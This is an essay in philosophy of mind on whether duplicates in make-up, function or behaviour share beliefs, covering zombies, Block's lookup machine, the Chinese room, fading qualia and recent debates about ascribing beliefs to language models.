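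In the PhilPapers survey, 717 people answered a question about the grounds of intentionality. Of these, 12.55% favoured the phenomenal view and 34.73% favoured causal or teleological views. So the claim that zombies have no beliefs probably needs a premise that most philosophers of mind don't hold, though there may be other ways to argue for it.

### An argument from rationality

Declan Smithies offers one. In *The Mental Lives of Zombies* (2012), he says that there are good empirical reasons to reject Searle's connection between consciousness and intentionality, but he argues that belief depends on consciousness because rationality does. Marasoiu (2016) sets out his main premises. Applied to zombies, the argument goes roughly like this:

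1. Beliefs are states with content that play a rational role. For example, evidence can make it reasonable to have them, and they can make it reasonable to act.
2. Anyone who has a state of this kind can know by introspection that they have it.
3. Any state that we can know about in this way is either conscious or the state it is because of its relation to consciousness.
4. So every belief is either conscious or the belief it is because of its relation to consciousness.
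5. A zombie has no conscious states, and none of its states is related to consciousness in the right way.
6. So a zombie has no beliefs.

An advantage of this argument is that it doesn't apply to every unconscious representation. A state early in visual processing might represent an edge, but calling that state unreasonable would make no sense, so the first premise doesn't cover it.

The difficulty is that "introspection" is ambiguous in 2 and 3. Ruth's zombie can tell you what it believes as reliably as Ruth can. If you ask whether it thinks there is life on Mars, it can answer without watching its own behaviour. If this counts as introspection, 3 looks false, because the zombie can introspect without consciousness. If introspection has to be conscious, 3 is much more plausible, but then someone who thinks zombies have beliefs has no reason to accept 2. The zombie weighs evidence, notices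 contradictions and changes its mind exactly as Ruth does. Smithies needs to show that it does none of this rationally, which is hard to do without already assuming that rationality requires consciousness.

Smithies does raise a good question for the other side. Beliefs usually dispose people both to act in certain ways and to have certain conscious thoughts, so why should we define belief by its effects on behaviour and ignore its effects on consciousness? Philosophers once had a reason, because they hoped to explain the whole mind in terms of behaviour. But someone who thinks consciousness can't be explained this way, as Chalmers does, no longer has that reason.

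### Beliefs without conscious thoughts

If Ruth believes there is life on Mars, she still believes it during dreamless sleep. Philosophers call a belief that someone has while not thinking about it a standing belief. Standing beliefs show that having a belief can't require being conscious at the time.

Smithies accepts this. He analyzes belief as a disposition to make a conscious judgment. (Unlike Chalmers, he uses "judgment" for a conscious episode.) If someone woke Ruth and asked her about Mars, she would consciously judge that there is life there. Her zombie would give the same answer, but it has no disposition to judge consciously.

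It is slightly strange that, on this view, when Ruth and her zombie are both asleep, physically identical and experiencing nothing, only Ruth has beliefs. They differ only in what would happen if they woke up. This is coherent, since a lump of sugar is soluble even if it never touches water. But the sugar's solubility depends on the laws of nature, and so does Ruth's disposition. The zombie's brain is in the same state as hers, and under our laws that state would lead to a conscious judgment, but the zombie's world lacks whatever laws connect brains with experience.

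Searle's connection principle excludes zombie beliefs only if "in principle" means "under the laws of the zombie's own world". If it meant "under the actual laws of nature", the zombie's states would be accessible to consciousness in principle, and the connection principle would not exclude its having beliefs.

Unconscious beliefs are harder to accommodate, because some people seem to have beliefs that they would never consciously accept. In Christopher Peacocke's example, an academic sincerely judges that foreign degrees are as good as domestic ones, but her votes on a hiring committee suggest that she believes otherwise. Smithies replies that she may have inconsistent beliefs, and would judge foreign degrees to be worse in some other setting. If there is no such setting, he says, she doesn't believe that they are worse and only acts in many ways as if she did.

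That last answer seems hard to accept. If she always votes against candidates with foreign degrees, and finds fault with references she would otherwise admire, the natural explanation is that she thinks their degrees are worse. Chalmers similarly points out that people found Freud's idea of unconscious beliefs intelligible, which suggests that their concept of belief already didn't require a conscious quality. Searle can handle many of Freud's cases, because a patient might eventually become conscious of a repressed belief. But this also makes it harder to find a case that counts against his principle.

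Smithies can respond with cases such as Galen Strawson's Weather Watchers, imaginary creatures rooted to the ground who think about the local weather but have no dispositions to behave in any way. They seem to have beliefs. If they do, belief doesn't require a disposition to behave in certain ways. But this doesn't show that belief requires consciousness, because either a disposition to behave or a disposition to have conscious experiences might be enough. It may also be that our ordinary concept of belief doesn't settle what to say about creatures with only one of these kinds of disposition, and then there may be no fact about whether a zombie believes that there is life on Mars.

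### When zombies would be duplicates without beliefs

Zombies are an example of complete duplicates without beliefs only if zombies are possible and belief requires consciousness. Searle seems to accept versions of both claims. According to Chalmers, Searle grants that zombies are logically possible, and Searle's connection principle implies that they would have no beliefs. Someone who thinks zombies are possible but defines belief by its causal role should say that Ruth's zombie has beliefs, except perhaps some about its own experience.

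A physicalist can accept that belief requires consciousness and still deny that a complete physical duplicate of Ruth could lack beliefs because it lacked consciousness. If the physical facts about Ruth make it metaphysically necessary that she is conscious, the same facts make it necessary that her duplicate is too. So the connection principle threatens psychophysical supervenience only if consciousness itself fails to supervene on the physical.

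Even if both claims are true, Chalmers thinks psychophysical laws probably make zombies nomologically impossible. If he is right, nobody could make a copy of Ruth that lacks consciousness, so nobody could make one that lacks beliefs for that reason.

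## Systems alike only in behaviour or functional organisation

Suppose an engineer builds a system out of silicon chips that answers every question just as Ruth would. Psychophysical supervenience doesn't settle whether the system believes anything, because the thesis rules out mental differences only between things that are physically alike, and the system is physically very unlike Ruth. The system may lack Ruth's beliefs or share them, just as two paintings made with different pigments can have the same colours.

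To reach a verdict, we need the further thesis that belief supervenes on something the system and Ruth have in common. One candidate is behaviour, actual and possible. Another is functional organisation, if the chips affect one another in the same pattern as Ruth's neurons. As long as the physical laws stay fixed, either version of the thesis implies that a complete duplicate of Ruth shares her beliefs, because it shares her behaviour and organisation. But both versions could be false even if a complete duplicate had to share her beliefs.

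### A machine that looks up its replies

Behaviour probably doesn't determine every belief. An actor who never dropped the act could behave as if he believed there was life on Mars when he didn't. But he would still have many other beliefs, including some about how to keep up the act. It is harder to imagine something that behaves like a thinker but has no thoughts at all.

Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, describes a machine that is supposed to be like this. A judge and the machine type sentences to each other in turn for an hour. Beforehand, a huge team of programmers has listed every possible conversation of that length in which the machine's side is sensible, and recorded the list on tape. The machine then works like this:

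1. The judge types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds all the conversations on its tape that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The judge types another sentence, C.
4. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence.

The machine continues this way until the hour is up. If the programmers had a good enough theory of Ruth's psychology, they could keep only the conversations in which the machine says what she would say. The machine would then answer "yes", as Ruth would, when asked whether there is life on Mars.

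Block thinks that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". By "intelligence" he means something like having thought or reason. He adds in a note that the machine has no mental states, so he would deny that it has beliefs.

The example doesn't depend on typing. Block argues that a thinking being could have sense organs that register only a limited number of different inputs, like a camera that records a grid of black and white dots. In any finite time, it could receive only a finite number of input sequences. Programmers could in principle list them all and store a movement for each, producing a robot that acts like a person in every situation.

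Block thinks that the machine lacks intelligence because its processing is so simple. One might instead think it lacks intelligence because the programmers did its thinking. Block describes a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. He plays brilliantly, but this is no evidence that he is clever. However, Block thinks that the machine would be just as mindless if it had come into existence by accident, with no programmers.

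He can't say much about what richer processing would involve, but he doesn't require it to resemble ours. He thinks that if we talked and traded with Martians for years, and then found that their psychological mechanisms were very different from ours, it would be chauvinism to conclude that they weren't intelligent. He claims only that at least one way of producing the right behaviour doesn't involve thought.

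*Behaviorism and psychologism* replies that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not the nature of its processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. The paper is right to look more closely at behaviour, since Ruth and the machine differ in at least one way. Ruth could still answer a question in the sixty-first minute, but the machine would have nothing left on its tape. Block answers that people can't go on for ever either, and that programmers could prepare a tape for a longer conversation. A tape that lasted longer than any human life would remove this difference, but would also make the machine much larger.

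### How large the machine would be

Suppose that a conversation contains 1,000 words and that each could be any of 50,000. The number of possible strings is 50,000 multiplied by itself 1,000 times:

50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = 5¹⁰⁰⁰ × 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁶⁹⁹ × 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁶⁹⁹

The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Even if each atom could store a whole conversation, the machine would need about 10⁴⁶¹⁹ such universes.

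Most of these strings are nonsense, and the programmers would leave them out, but too many would remain. If only two words on average made sense at each place, there would still be 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, conversations. Block's own estimate is 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, assuming that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them.

He suggests ways to reduce what the machine must store. It could store a tree with a single reply to each thing the judge might say. If the judge supplies half of the 1,000 words, the tree has about 50,000⁵⁰⁰, or 10²³⁴⁹, branches. The judge and the machine could also use Basic English, which has 850 words, but the original list would still contain about 10²⁹²⁹ strings.

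These figures don't quite show that the machine is nomologically impossible, because the number of atoms isn't fixed by a law of nature, and the same laws might allow a far larger universe. But the machine also has to find its reply before the judge gives up. Nothing travels faster than light, so searching a store bigger than the observable universe would take billions of years. Packing the tape more tightly would eventually make it collapse into a black hole.

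Block replies that matter in some part of the universe might be infinitely divisible, in which case the whole tape might fit into something the size of a head. He says that nothing in contemporary physics rules this out, but that is a weak reason to think the laws of physics allow it. He also suggests a hybrid with fewer stored conversations and a set of conversational tricks, which might do as well as most people, since people get bored and misread things. This is more realistic, but doing about as well as most people doesn't make the machine a behavioural duplicate of Ruth. And the more the tricks have to do, the less obvious it is that the machine doesn't think.

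Whether Block needs the machine to be nomologically possible depends on what he is arguing against. His main target is a claim about what intelligence is, and a machine that is possible only under other laws of nature is enough to refute that. Likewise, a single metaphysically possible machine that behaves like a believer but has no beliefs is enough to refute the claim that belief supervenes on behaviour in every metaphysically possible world.

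A more modest claim is that, under the actual laws of nature, anything that behaves just as Ruth does has beliefs. The machine is no objection to this claim if those laws rule it out. Block says in a note that such a correlation would need an explanation, perhaps that only certain cognitive structures can produce the behaviour, and that we should then identify intelligence with the structure. That seems right about what intelligence is, but someone who wants to know whether a real system has beliefs could still rely on the correlation. It is hard to show that the correlation exists, because ruling out one enormous machine doesn't rule out every smaller system that behaves like a thinker without being one.

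### Belief as a matter of the surface

Some philosophers would accept that Block's machine has beliefs, or at least something close to them. In *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, Schwitzgebel defends the view that whether something has a belief depends entirely on fairly obvious facts about it, not on its brain states or cognitive architecture. On the simplest version, only actual and possible behaviour matters. He says an entity made of solid balsa wood would then believe that plaid dungarees are hideous if it would always act and react just like someone who believes this. He presumes that such an entity is physically impossible.

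His own version also includes experience. To believe that the dungarees are hideous is to be disposed to say so if asked, to refuse to wear them, to feel revolted at the sight of them and to think less of a friend's taste for buying them. Dispositions to draw conclusions and form intentions also count, but he thinks we can ultimately explain them in terms of behaviour and experience. Belief is therefore like extraversion. Extraverts have brains that make them outgoing, but anything with the same dispositions would be just as extraverted, whatever was inside it.

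Schwitzgebel doesn't discuss Block's machine in the paper, but the two versions of the view have different implications for it. If only behaviour matters, the robot version of the machine has all the beliefs that its behaviour suggests, at least for as long as its tape lasts, and so does the typing version if verbal behaviour is enough. If experience matters as well, it depends on whether the machine has any. Schwitzgebel says that something with no experience at all could at best be an in-between case, which matches the stereotype of a believer in some important respects and not in others. So a machine without experience might sort of believe that there is life on Mars.

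Schwitzgebel's main argument is practical. We care what our friends believe because we care what they will do, feel and infer. Suppose Trina and Jordan are alike in all these ways but have different architectures, and we say that Trina "believes" things and Jordan "schmelieves" them. We would soon want a word for what they have in common, and Schwitzgebel thinks we would find it more useful than the other two and use it as we now use "believe".

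This is a good argument against requiring believers to be built like us, but Block doesn't require that either, since he counts the Martians as intelligent. The disagreement is about whether *any* architecture will do. Jordan's case helps little with that question unless we imagine that he looks up his replies. If we found out he did, some of us would probably stop saying that he believed them.

Block's machine also has nothing inside it that corresponds to a belief about Mars. If the judge asks about Mars in the fifth minute and about inhabited planets in the fortieth, the machine looks up its answers in separate entries, and no single state produces both. One could object that a belief is supposed to explain why someone gives both answers. Schwitzgebel points out that "because" doesn't always introduce an inner cause. A glass can break because it is fragile, and fragility is a disposition.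 But a glass is fragile because of how its parts hold together, which also explains why it would break if hit somewhere else. The machine's answers about Mars fit together only because each entry happens to fit the others.

### Functionalism and the Chinese room

Functionalism takes this inner organisation into account, since it defines mental states by their causal roles. For example, it defines the belief that there is life on Mars as a state that certain evidence tends to cause, that combines with other beliefs to produce new ones, and that leads someone who wants to be truthful to say "yes" when asked whether there is.

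Davidson pointed out that each attempt to define a belief by behaviour has to mention further mental states. Functionalists can avoid this problem with a method of David Lewis's, which defines all the states together. Write down everything the theory says about how mental states affect one another, respond to stimuli and produce behaviour. Then replace each mental term with a variable, and call the result T(x₁, …, xₙ). If x₁ replaces "the belief that there is life on Mars", the definition is:

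Ruth believes that there is life on Mars if and only if ∃x₁…∃xₙ(T(x₁, …, xₙ) & Ruth is in x₁)

In words, some states are related as the theory requires, and Ruth is in the first of them. The right-hand side uses no mental terms and doesn't mention neurons, so Martians and silicon chips could satisfy it. Block's machine apparently doesn't, because it has no state that plays the role of x₁. A functionalist can therefore agree with Block about the machine.

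Chalmers describes a functional organisation as a number of components, the states each can be in, and the rules by which each component's next state depends on the current states and inputs. Functional duplicates share an organisation detailed enough to determine their behaviour, and are in corresponding states. If functionalism is true, a silicon functional duplicate of Ruth believes what she does, at least if its surroundings and history don't affect what it believes.

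Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, gives the best-known argument against this. He imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. He knows no Chinese, but the rules tell him which symbols to hand out in response to the symbols that come in, and he identifies them only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the incoming symbols are stories and questions about the stories, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He concludes:

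1. In the room, he runs the program for understanding Chinese, whatever that program may be.
2. He doesn't understand any Chinese.
3. So running a program isn't enough for understanding.

Searle's room works like Block's machine only if the rulebook is just a list of replies. Since he allows any program, we can choose one that copies the organisation of a Chinese speaker's brain, neuron by neuron. The example then threatens the thesis that belief supervenes on functional organisation, provided that the rules, the paper and the man together have that organisation and don't just calculate what a system with it would do.

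The most common answer is the systems reply. Its defenders, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, say that the example makes us consider the wrong agent. They say that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and the paper, and that the system as a whole understands Chinese.

Searle responds to the systems reply by imagining that he memorises the rules and does all the work in his head. The whole system is now inside him, and he still doesn't understand Chinese. He infers that the system doesn't either, because it is just a part of him. This doesn't follow, because a part can have a property that the whole lacks. If the program has its own beliefs about hamburgers, they needn't be available to the man who works through its rules. Searle insists that the part of him that handles Chinese knows only that one squiggle follows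 another. That is all he himself knows about the symbols, but a defender of the systems reply denies that it is all the system knows.

Searle complains that the systems reply assumes that the system understands. That is fair if the only evidence of understanding is that the system gives good answers. A functionalist can add that the system has the same organisation as someone who understands Chinese, but this will only persuade people who already think that organisation matters to understanding.

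The speed of the room may also affect our intuitions. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons. If Searle updated one every second without sleeping, he would need more than 3,000 years to update them all once. We can't easily form a reliable intuition about whether such a slow process involves understanding.

In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, Searle allows that a thinking machine might be made out of silicon chips. He thinks brains have causal powers that produce thoughts about things, and that running the right program doesn't guarantee those powers. So he could accept that a silicon duplicate of Ruth has beliefs, but he would deny that it has them just because of its organisation.

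### Replacing neurons one at a time

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, argues that under the actual laws of nature, functional duplicates of a conscious being have the same experiences. Applied to Ruth, his first argument goes like this:

1. Suppose that a silicon functional duplicate of Ruth could exist under the actual laws and have no experience.
2. Then there could be a series of cases between Ruth and the duplicate. In each case, a few more of her neurons give way to chips that respond to signals exactly as the neurons did, so her organisation and behaviour stay the same.
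3. Somewhere along the series, her experience either disappears suddenly or fades.
4. It is unlikely to disappear suddenly, because a whole field of experience would then depend on a single neuron, and no known fundamental law has a gap like this.
5. It is also unlikely to fade. Halfway along, she would be watching a basketball game and insisting that the players' shirts were bright red, when she was experiencing only a faint pink. She would be conscious and rational but wrong about nearly everything she was experiencing.
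6. So the supposition in 1 is probably false.

Chalmers's second argument is about functional duplicates that have different experiences. Suppose Ruth sees red where her silicon duplicate sees blue. Somewhere along the series, there must be two neighbouring cases that differ in at most a tenth of the brain but have noticeably different experiences. We could then fit someone with both the neural circuit and the silicon one, and a switch between them. As we flipped the switch, their experience of an apple would change from red to blue and back without their noticing. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than the fading of experience.

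He doesn't claim that either argument is a proof. Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the conclusion allows functional duplicates to differ in experience under other laws, and that it also allows that only neurons and similar cells could have the right organisation under our laws. In that case Ruth would have no silicon duplicates for the conclusion to apply to.

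We can't simply replace "experience" with "belief" in the first argument. Step 5 requires the half-silicon Ruth to still judge that the shirts are bright red. Chalmers assumes that she does because her judgments stay the same if her functioning does, but that is close to what we would be trying to prove.

Chalmers defends part of this assumption. Searle had suggested that the patient might think "I'm going totally blind" while hearing her own voice calmly describe a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in her brain could support such a thought, since the remaining neurons are doing just what they did before and the chips surely aren't supporting it either. This is a good reason to think that the replacement wouldn't give her new beliefs, but it doesn't show that she would keep her old ones.

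If her beliefs faded, it might be indeterminate halfway through whether she believed that there was life on Mars. She would still say that she did, but she need not be mistaken about her own mind, because her beliefs about what she believed could fade at the same rate. So she may not have the kind of false belief that made fading experience so implausible. It would still be strange for her beliefs to fade while she argued about Mars as well as ever, but mainly to people who already think that systems that function alike have the same beliefs.

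The argument does help indirectly. Some philosophers would deny beliefs to a silicon duplicate because they think belief requires consciousness, and Chalmers gives them a reason to think the duplicate would be conscious. On Schwitzgebel's view, it would then have beliefs, since it would match Ruth in both behaviour and experience. A philosopher who thinks belief also requires a certain history could accept that Ruth keeps her beliefs while surgeons replace her neurons, and still deny that a newly made silicon copy has any.

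Chalmers extends his argument to a system like the Chinese room. Tiny people could replace the neurons one by one, then gradually take on each other's tasks until one person did all the work and kept written records. If the causal organisation survived, the system would have experiences, though the person doing the work wouldn't share them. This gives the systems reply some support that doesn't depend on how good the room's answers are. But the argument concerns experience, so it supports the claim that the system understands only if understanding accompanies experience.

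### From the widest base to the narrowest

The table orders the physical bases on which belief might supervene from most to least inclusive, with the physical laws held fixed. A counterexample to supervenience on one base is also a counterexample to supervenience on those below it, unless we add the missing facts back in.

| Base | Counterexample | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic make-up, surroundings and history | A zombie, if zombies are possible and belief requires consciousness | Something could match Ruth in every physical respect and have no beliefs |
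| Intrinsic make-up | Twin Earth | Intrinsic duplicates can have different beliefs |
| Intrinsic make-up | Swampman, if Davidson is right | An intrinsic duplicate can have no beliefs |
| Functional organisation | The Chinese room, if it copies a speaker's organisation and the systems reply fails | The right organisation can exist without understanding |
| Behaviour | The perfect actor | Behavioural duplicates can have different beliefs |
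| Behaviour | Block's machine | A behavioural duplicate can have no beliefs |

The second base needs a small correction because of the pulselings. Intrinsic duplicates count as functional duplicates only if they also have the same local dispositions.

We can also add surroundings and history to either of the last two bases. Swampman would then no longer be a counterexample, since he has the wrong history. Block's machine could still be a counterexample to supervenience on behaviour and history combined, if a machine could have had a physical history like Ruth's and still looked up all its replies.

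Schwitzgebel's base isn't in the table because it includes experience, which may not be physical. If Chalmers is right that functional organisation fixes experience under the actual laws, Schwitzgebel's base belongs between organisation and behaviour. Either way, a zombie is at most a partial counterexample to it, because the zombie differs from Ruth in experience.

The counterexamples also differ in which laws they require. Swampman is consistent with the actual laws, but zombies probably require different psychophysical laws, and Block's machine probably requires different physical laws. So behaving like Ruth and having a history like hers might guarantee having beliefs in our world, but not in every possible world.

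## What the ascription of beliefs assumes about duplicates

As far as anyone knows, Ruth has no physical duplicate. People still ascribe beliefs to her neighbours, to dogs and increasingly to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Many of these ascriptions seem to rest on an inference like this one:

1. Ruth believes that there is life on Mars.
2. This system shares base B with Ruth.
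3. In every nomologically possible case, anything that shares base B with a believer has the same belief.
4. So this system believes that there is life on Mars.

A weaker version of the third premise is that anything that shares B with a believer has some beliefs. Whether either version is true depends on what B includes.

| Base | What shares it with Ruth | Is the third premise true? |
|---|---|---|
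| Intrinsic make-up, surroundings and history | Nothing that we know of | Yes on most views, but not if psychophysical laws leave belief partly to chance |
| Intrinsic make-up | Nothing that we know of | Not for beliefs about water or Mars, if externalists are right. Not even in the weaker version, if Davidson is right about Swampman |
| Functional organisation | Perhaps a silicon copy, if anyone could build one | Yes, if functionalism is true and surroundings and history don't matter. No, if Searle is right |
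| Behaviour, actual and possible | Perhaps a perfect imitation | Not for every belief, because of the perfect actor. The weaker version may be true, since the laws of nature probably rule out Block's machine |

Including more in a base makes the third premise easier to accept, but it also makes it harder to find anything that satisfies the second. Ruth's neighbour Sam isn't a duplicate of her in any of these ways. He votes differently and couldn't find Vienna on a map. If we say that he too believes there is life on Mars, we must be relying on much less than his whole behaviour or organisation. Perhaps he said so, apparently sincerely, after reading the same newspaper as Ruth. The third premise is then that this limited similarity is enough for him to share her belief. Supervenience doesn't support that, because even if anything exactly like Ruth shares her belief, it doesn't follow that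 anything roughly like her does.

### When physical evidence makes no difference

Suppose that even complete duplicates could differ in belief, and that we start with a probability of 0.5 that some system has beliefs. We then collect physical evidence E, which might include everything the system says and a full scan of its insides. By Bayes' theorem, the new probability is:

P(belief | E) = P(E | belief) × 0.5 / [P(E | belief) × 0.5 + P(E | no belief) × 0.5]

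If E had a probability of 0.3 whether or not the system had beliefs, the probability that it has beliefs given E would be 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.15) = 0.5. This is the same as before we observed E, and no amount of further evidence of this kind would change it. If E had a probability of 0.6 with belief and 0.2 without it, the answer would be 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75.

So the result depends on E being equally likely either way, and this doesn't follow just because complete duplicates could differ. Suppose a law gives anything in Ruth's complete physical state a 0.9 chance of having beliefs. Her duplicates could then differ, but learning that a system was in that state should raise our probability that it has beliefs from 0.5 to 0.9.

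Suppose one hypothesis is that physical states like Ruth's bring beliefs with them, and another is that the physical world is just the same but Ruth has no beliefs. Because the two hypotheses agree about everything physical, any scan result is equally probable under both. No scan could favour either, so we would have to keep whatever probabilities we began with, which needn't be 0.5. Someone who thought the second hypothesis absurdly complicated could start by giving it a probability of 0.01, and no scan would change that.

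You might use your own case as evidence when comparing the hypothesis that everyone physically like you has beliefs with the hypothesis that each person independently has an even chance of having them. On the second hypothesis, your physical makeup doesn't settle whether you have beliefs, so the fact that you do is additional information. If you give each hypothesis a probability of 0.5, this fact raises the probability of the first to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25), or two thirds, because you were certain to have beliefs on the first and only 0.5 likely to have them on the second. However, you couldn't have discovered that you had no beliefs, so it is debatable whether having them should count as evidence. Even if it does, it is little evidence about machines, which aren't physically like you.

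### What weak supervenience allows us to infer

Suppose that a distant part of our universe contains a complete duplicate of Ruth. Weak supervenience implies that the two are mentally alike, so if we already know that Ruth believes there is life on Mars, we can conclude that her duplicate does too. If we are only 50% sure that Ruth has beliefs, the probability that both have them is also 50%, whereas it would be 25% if the two cases were independent. Weak supervenience alone doesn't establish whether either of them has beliefs.

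Weak supervenience also implies nothing about a duplicate that doesn't exist. Suppose an engineer is deciding whether to build a copy of a machine that has beliefs, and the copy would match the original in every property in the base. Weak supervenience guarantees that the copy will have the same beliefs if she builds it, since it will then be part of the actual world, but oddly leaves open what it would have believed if she doesn't. She presumably wants to know before she decides, and for that she needs strong supervenience, at least across the nomologically possible worlds.

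### Interpreting from behaviour and from everything physical

Davidson's radical interpreter has to work out what a speaker believes from what he says and does in various circumstances. In 1974 David Lewis asked how we could work out the beliefs, desires and meanings of a man called Karl from all the facts about him as a physical system. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, calls Lewis's project physical interpretation and contrasts it with Davidson's, which he describes as restricted to behaviour.

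If Block's machine behaves just as Ruth does in the same circumstances, Davidson's interpreter has no evidence that would justify treating them differently. Lewis's interpreter can see that the machine looks up its replies on a tape. But the physical facts alone don't settle whether this matters, so she also needs a theory of what makes a physical state a belief with a certain content.

Lewis's problem can be fully solved only if the physical facts about Karl determine what he believes. If his beliefs depend on his surroundings and past, those facts must include more than facts about his body. Davidson's interpreter can succeed only if behaviour and circumstances determine what a person believes, at least to the extent that there is a fact about it. So each method assumes that belief supervenes on the evidence that method uses, and Davidson's assumption is more demanding.

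Chalmers adds a third project, computational interpretation, which starts from the facts about a computation and its environment and applies naturally to language models. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in huge amounts of text. Training adjusts the model's weights, the strengths of the connections between its units. Developers then usually train the model further to be a helpful conversational partner. As the model processes a text, its units take on temporary values called activations.

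Nobody could attempt Lewis's problem in practice, because nobody knows all the physical facts about a person's brain. But researchers can record nearly every computational fact about a language model. Chalmers proposes a "thought logging" system that would turn these facts into a running list of what a model believes, wants and supposes. He thinks this will take decades, partly because nobody has a complete theory of what gives a state its content. Most existing theories explain content by what a state correlates with (information) or what it leads the system to do (use).

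Relying on use alone to ascribe beliefs can be risky, because behaviour in a few situations can suggest a belief that wider testing makes doubtful. In one experiment that Chalmers discusses, Meng and colleagues found activations in a middle layer of the model GPT-J that were important for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They altered the model so that it answered "Rome" instead. It then recommended travelling to Rome to see the tower, much as someone with a false belief would. But when researchers prompted a model altered this way with "Rome has a tower called", it didn't mention the Eiffel Tower. A person who believed that the tower was in Rome could normally complete either sentence.

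### Starting from conversation

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. They start from simple observations, such as that ChatGPT understands the question when we ask it what the capital of France is. They then use assumptions about how mental states fit together to infer that it has beliefs, desires and the rest of a mind.

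They think much scepticism rests on fallacies. One is to argue that a model is just a text predictor because it predicts text, which is like arguing that Michael Jordan is just a basketball player because he plays basketball. Another is to treat strange mistakes as evidence that a model has no mind. But small children make things up and give irrelevant answers, and nobody doubts that they have thoughts.

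These replies seem right, but they only remove some reasons for denying that ChatGPT has beliefs. The positive case depends on the opening observation, which a sceptic will reject because she thinks we observed ChatGPT produce the word "Paris" and inferred that it understood. Cappelen and Dever say they are not functionalists, so they aren't claiming that the right organisation is sufficient for belief. They rely on something closer to behaviour in conversation, but they can treat this behaviour as evidence of understanding without holding that anything that behaved this way would understand. Block's machine is therefore not a direct counterexample, but it would produce the same apparent observation, so we still need an account of when such observations mislead us.

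In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) defend a more cautious use of the same evidence. They argue that if a lifelong pen-pal's letters had convinced us that he had a mind, it would be arbitrary to change our view just because he turned out to be a machine. They conclude that we should ascribe a mind to something that appears to have one unless we find a specific reason not to.

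Grzankowski and colleagues consider two kinds of reason for not ascribing mental states to a model. The first is that the model's abilities may be fragile. If a student did well on her tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's, the tutor would start to doubt that she understood arithmetic. They accept that such failures can be good evidence, but point out that a failure may have another explanation. Models have had trouble counting the r's in "strawberry", for example, because they receive tokens rather than letters, which seems more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. The second kind of reason is that a model's training may explain its humanlike behaviour without any mental states. Grzankowski and colleagues don't think that either kind rules out all ascriptions, and they allow us to ascribe beliefs more readily than conscious experiences, because belief is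 less metaphysically demanding.

This is probably closer to how we ascribe beliefs to people like Sam. It replaces the third premise with the much weaker claim that behaviour like Ruth's is good evidence of belief unless we learn otherwise. But people disagree about what would count as learning otherwise. Anyone who thinks that belief requires consciousness may doubt from the start that the system has beliefs, because it is a computer program. The argument by Grzankowski and colleagues therefore depends on belief requiring as little as they say it does.

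In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin (2026) distinguishes deep mental concepts, which depend on how a system does something, from shallow ones, which depend much less on this. Some people report having no mental images but still do well on tasks for which others use them. We say that they manage without imagery, which suggests that imagery is a fairly deep concept. By contrast, if a friend avoids meat and campaigns against animal farming, we say she believes that eating meat is wrong without first finding out how her brain produces this pattern. If belief is a shallow concept, its base would be broad patterns of behaviour and function, which a model could have.

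Shevlin compares this view, on which language models are minimal cognitive agents, with two others. On the first, they are mindless machines, and it is a mistake to talk of their beliefs. On the second, they are mere roleplayers whose beliefs are fictional, although we can predict what a chatbot will say by treating it as a helpful assistant with beliefs, just as we can follow a character in a play.

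The roleplay view explains some cases well. When Anthropic had a version of its model Claude run a vending machine, it announced that it would deliver goods in a blue blazer and a red tie. It owned no clothes, so the announcement is easy to understand as roleplay. But Shevlin objects that we can understand characters in plays because actors and authors with real beliefs create them. If a language model has no beliefs, it is less clear why treating it as a believer works so well, particularly when it takes in new information and cooperates with others.

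A defender of the roleplay view could answer that millions of real authors wrote the model's training text. A film also lets us follow a character when no actor is present. This answer seems good for familiar remarks, but a film can't respond to a question that nobody anticipated. Something in the model has to select an appropriate reply, and we wanted to know whether that something involves beliefs.

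Shevlin also suggests that belief may come in degrees along several dimensions, such as how well a state responds to evidence and how freely it combines with others. A language model's states might then resemble Ruth's beliefs more than a chess computer's do, but less than Sam's do. If he is right, the question "Does it believe that there is life on Mars?" may not have a yes-or-no answer, and a base could be enough for some features of belief but not all.

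### Representations and dispositions to act

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein examine the internals of language models. They ask whether the models have internal states that represent the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act. They think nearly every theory of belief requires some combination of the two.

Their main example of representation is Othello-GPT, a small model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They gave it no description of the board or the rules, but it learned to produce mostly legal moves. Li and colleagues then trained separate programs, called probes, to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the model's activations. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time.

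A probe might find information that the model never uses. To test this, researchers changed the activations corresponding to a black piece on a square to those corresponding to a white one, and the model's moves changed to suit the altered board. The model also played equally well in games with an opening move left out of its training, which makes it hard to explain its success by memorisation.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet the main conditions in several theories of representation. The models' internal states carry information about the world, affect what the models say, and support reasoning. The structure of these states can also mirror what they represent. For theories based on selection, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training plays the role that evolution plays for animals.

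The last condition matters for duplicates. Suppose a faulty disk produced a file with exactly the same weights as a trained model. The accidental model would give the same answers, but on a selection theory it would represent nothing, because no training had selected its states. Like Swampman, it would lack the required history. The other conditions depend mostly on causal organisation and present relations to the world, so the accidental model could meet most of them.

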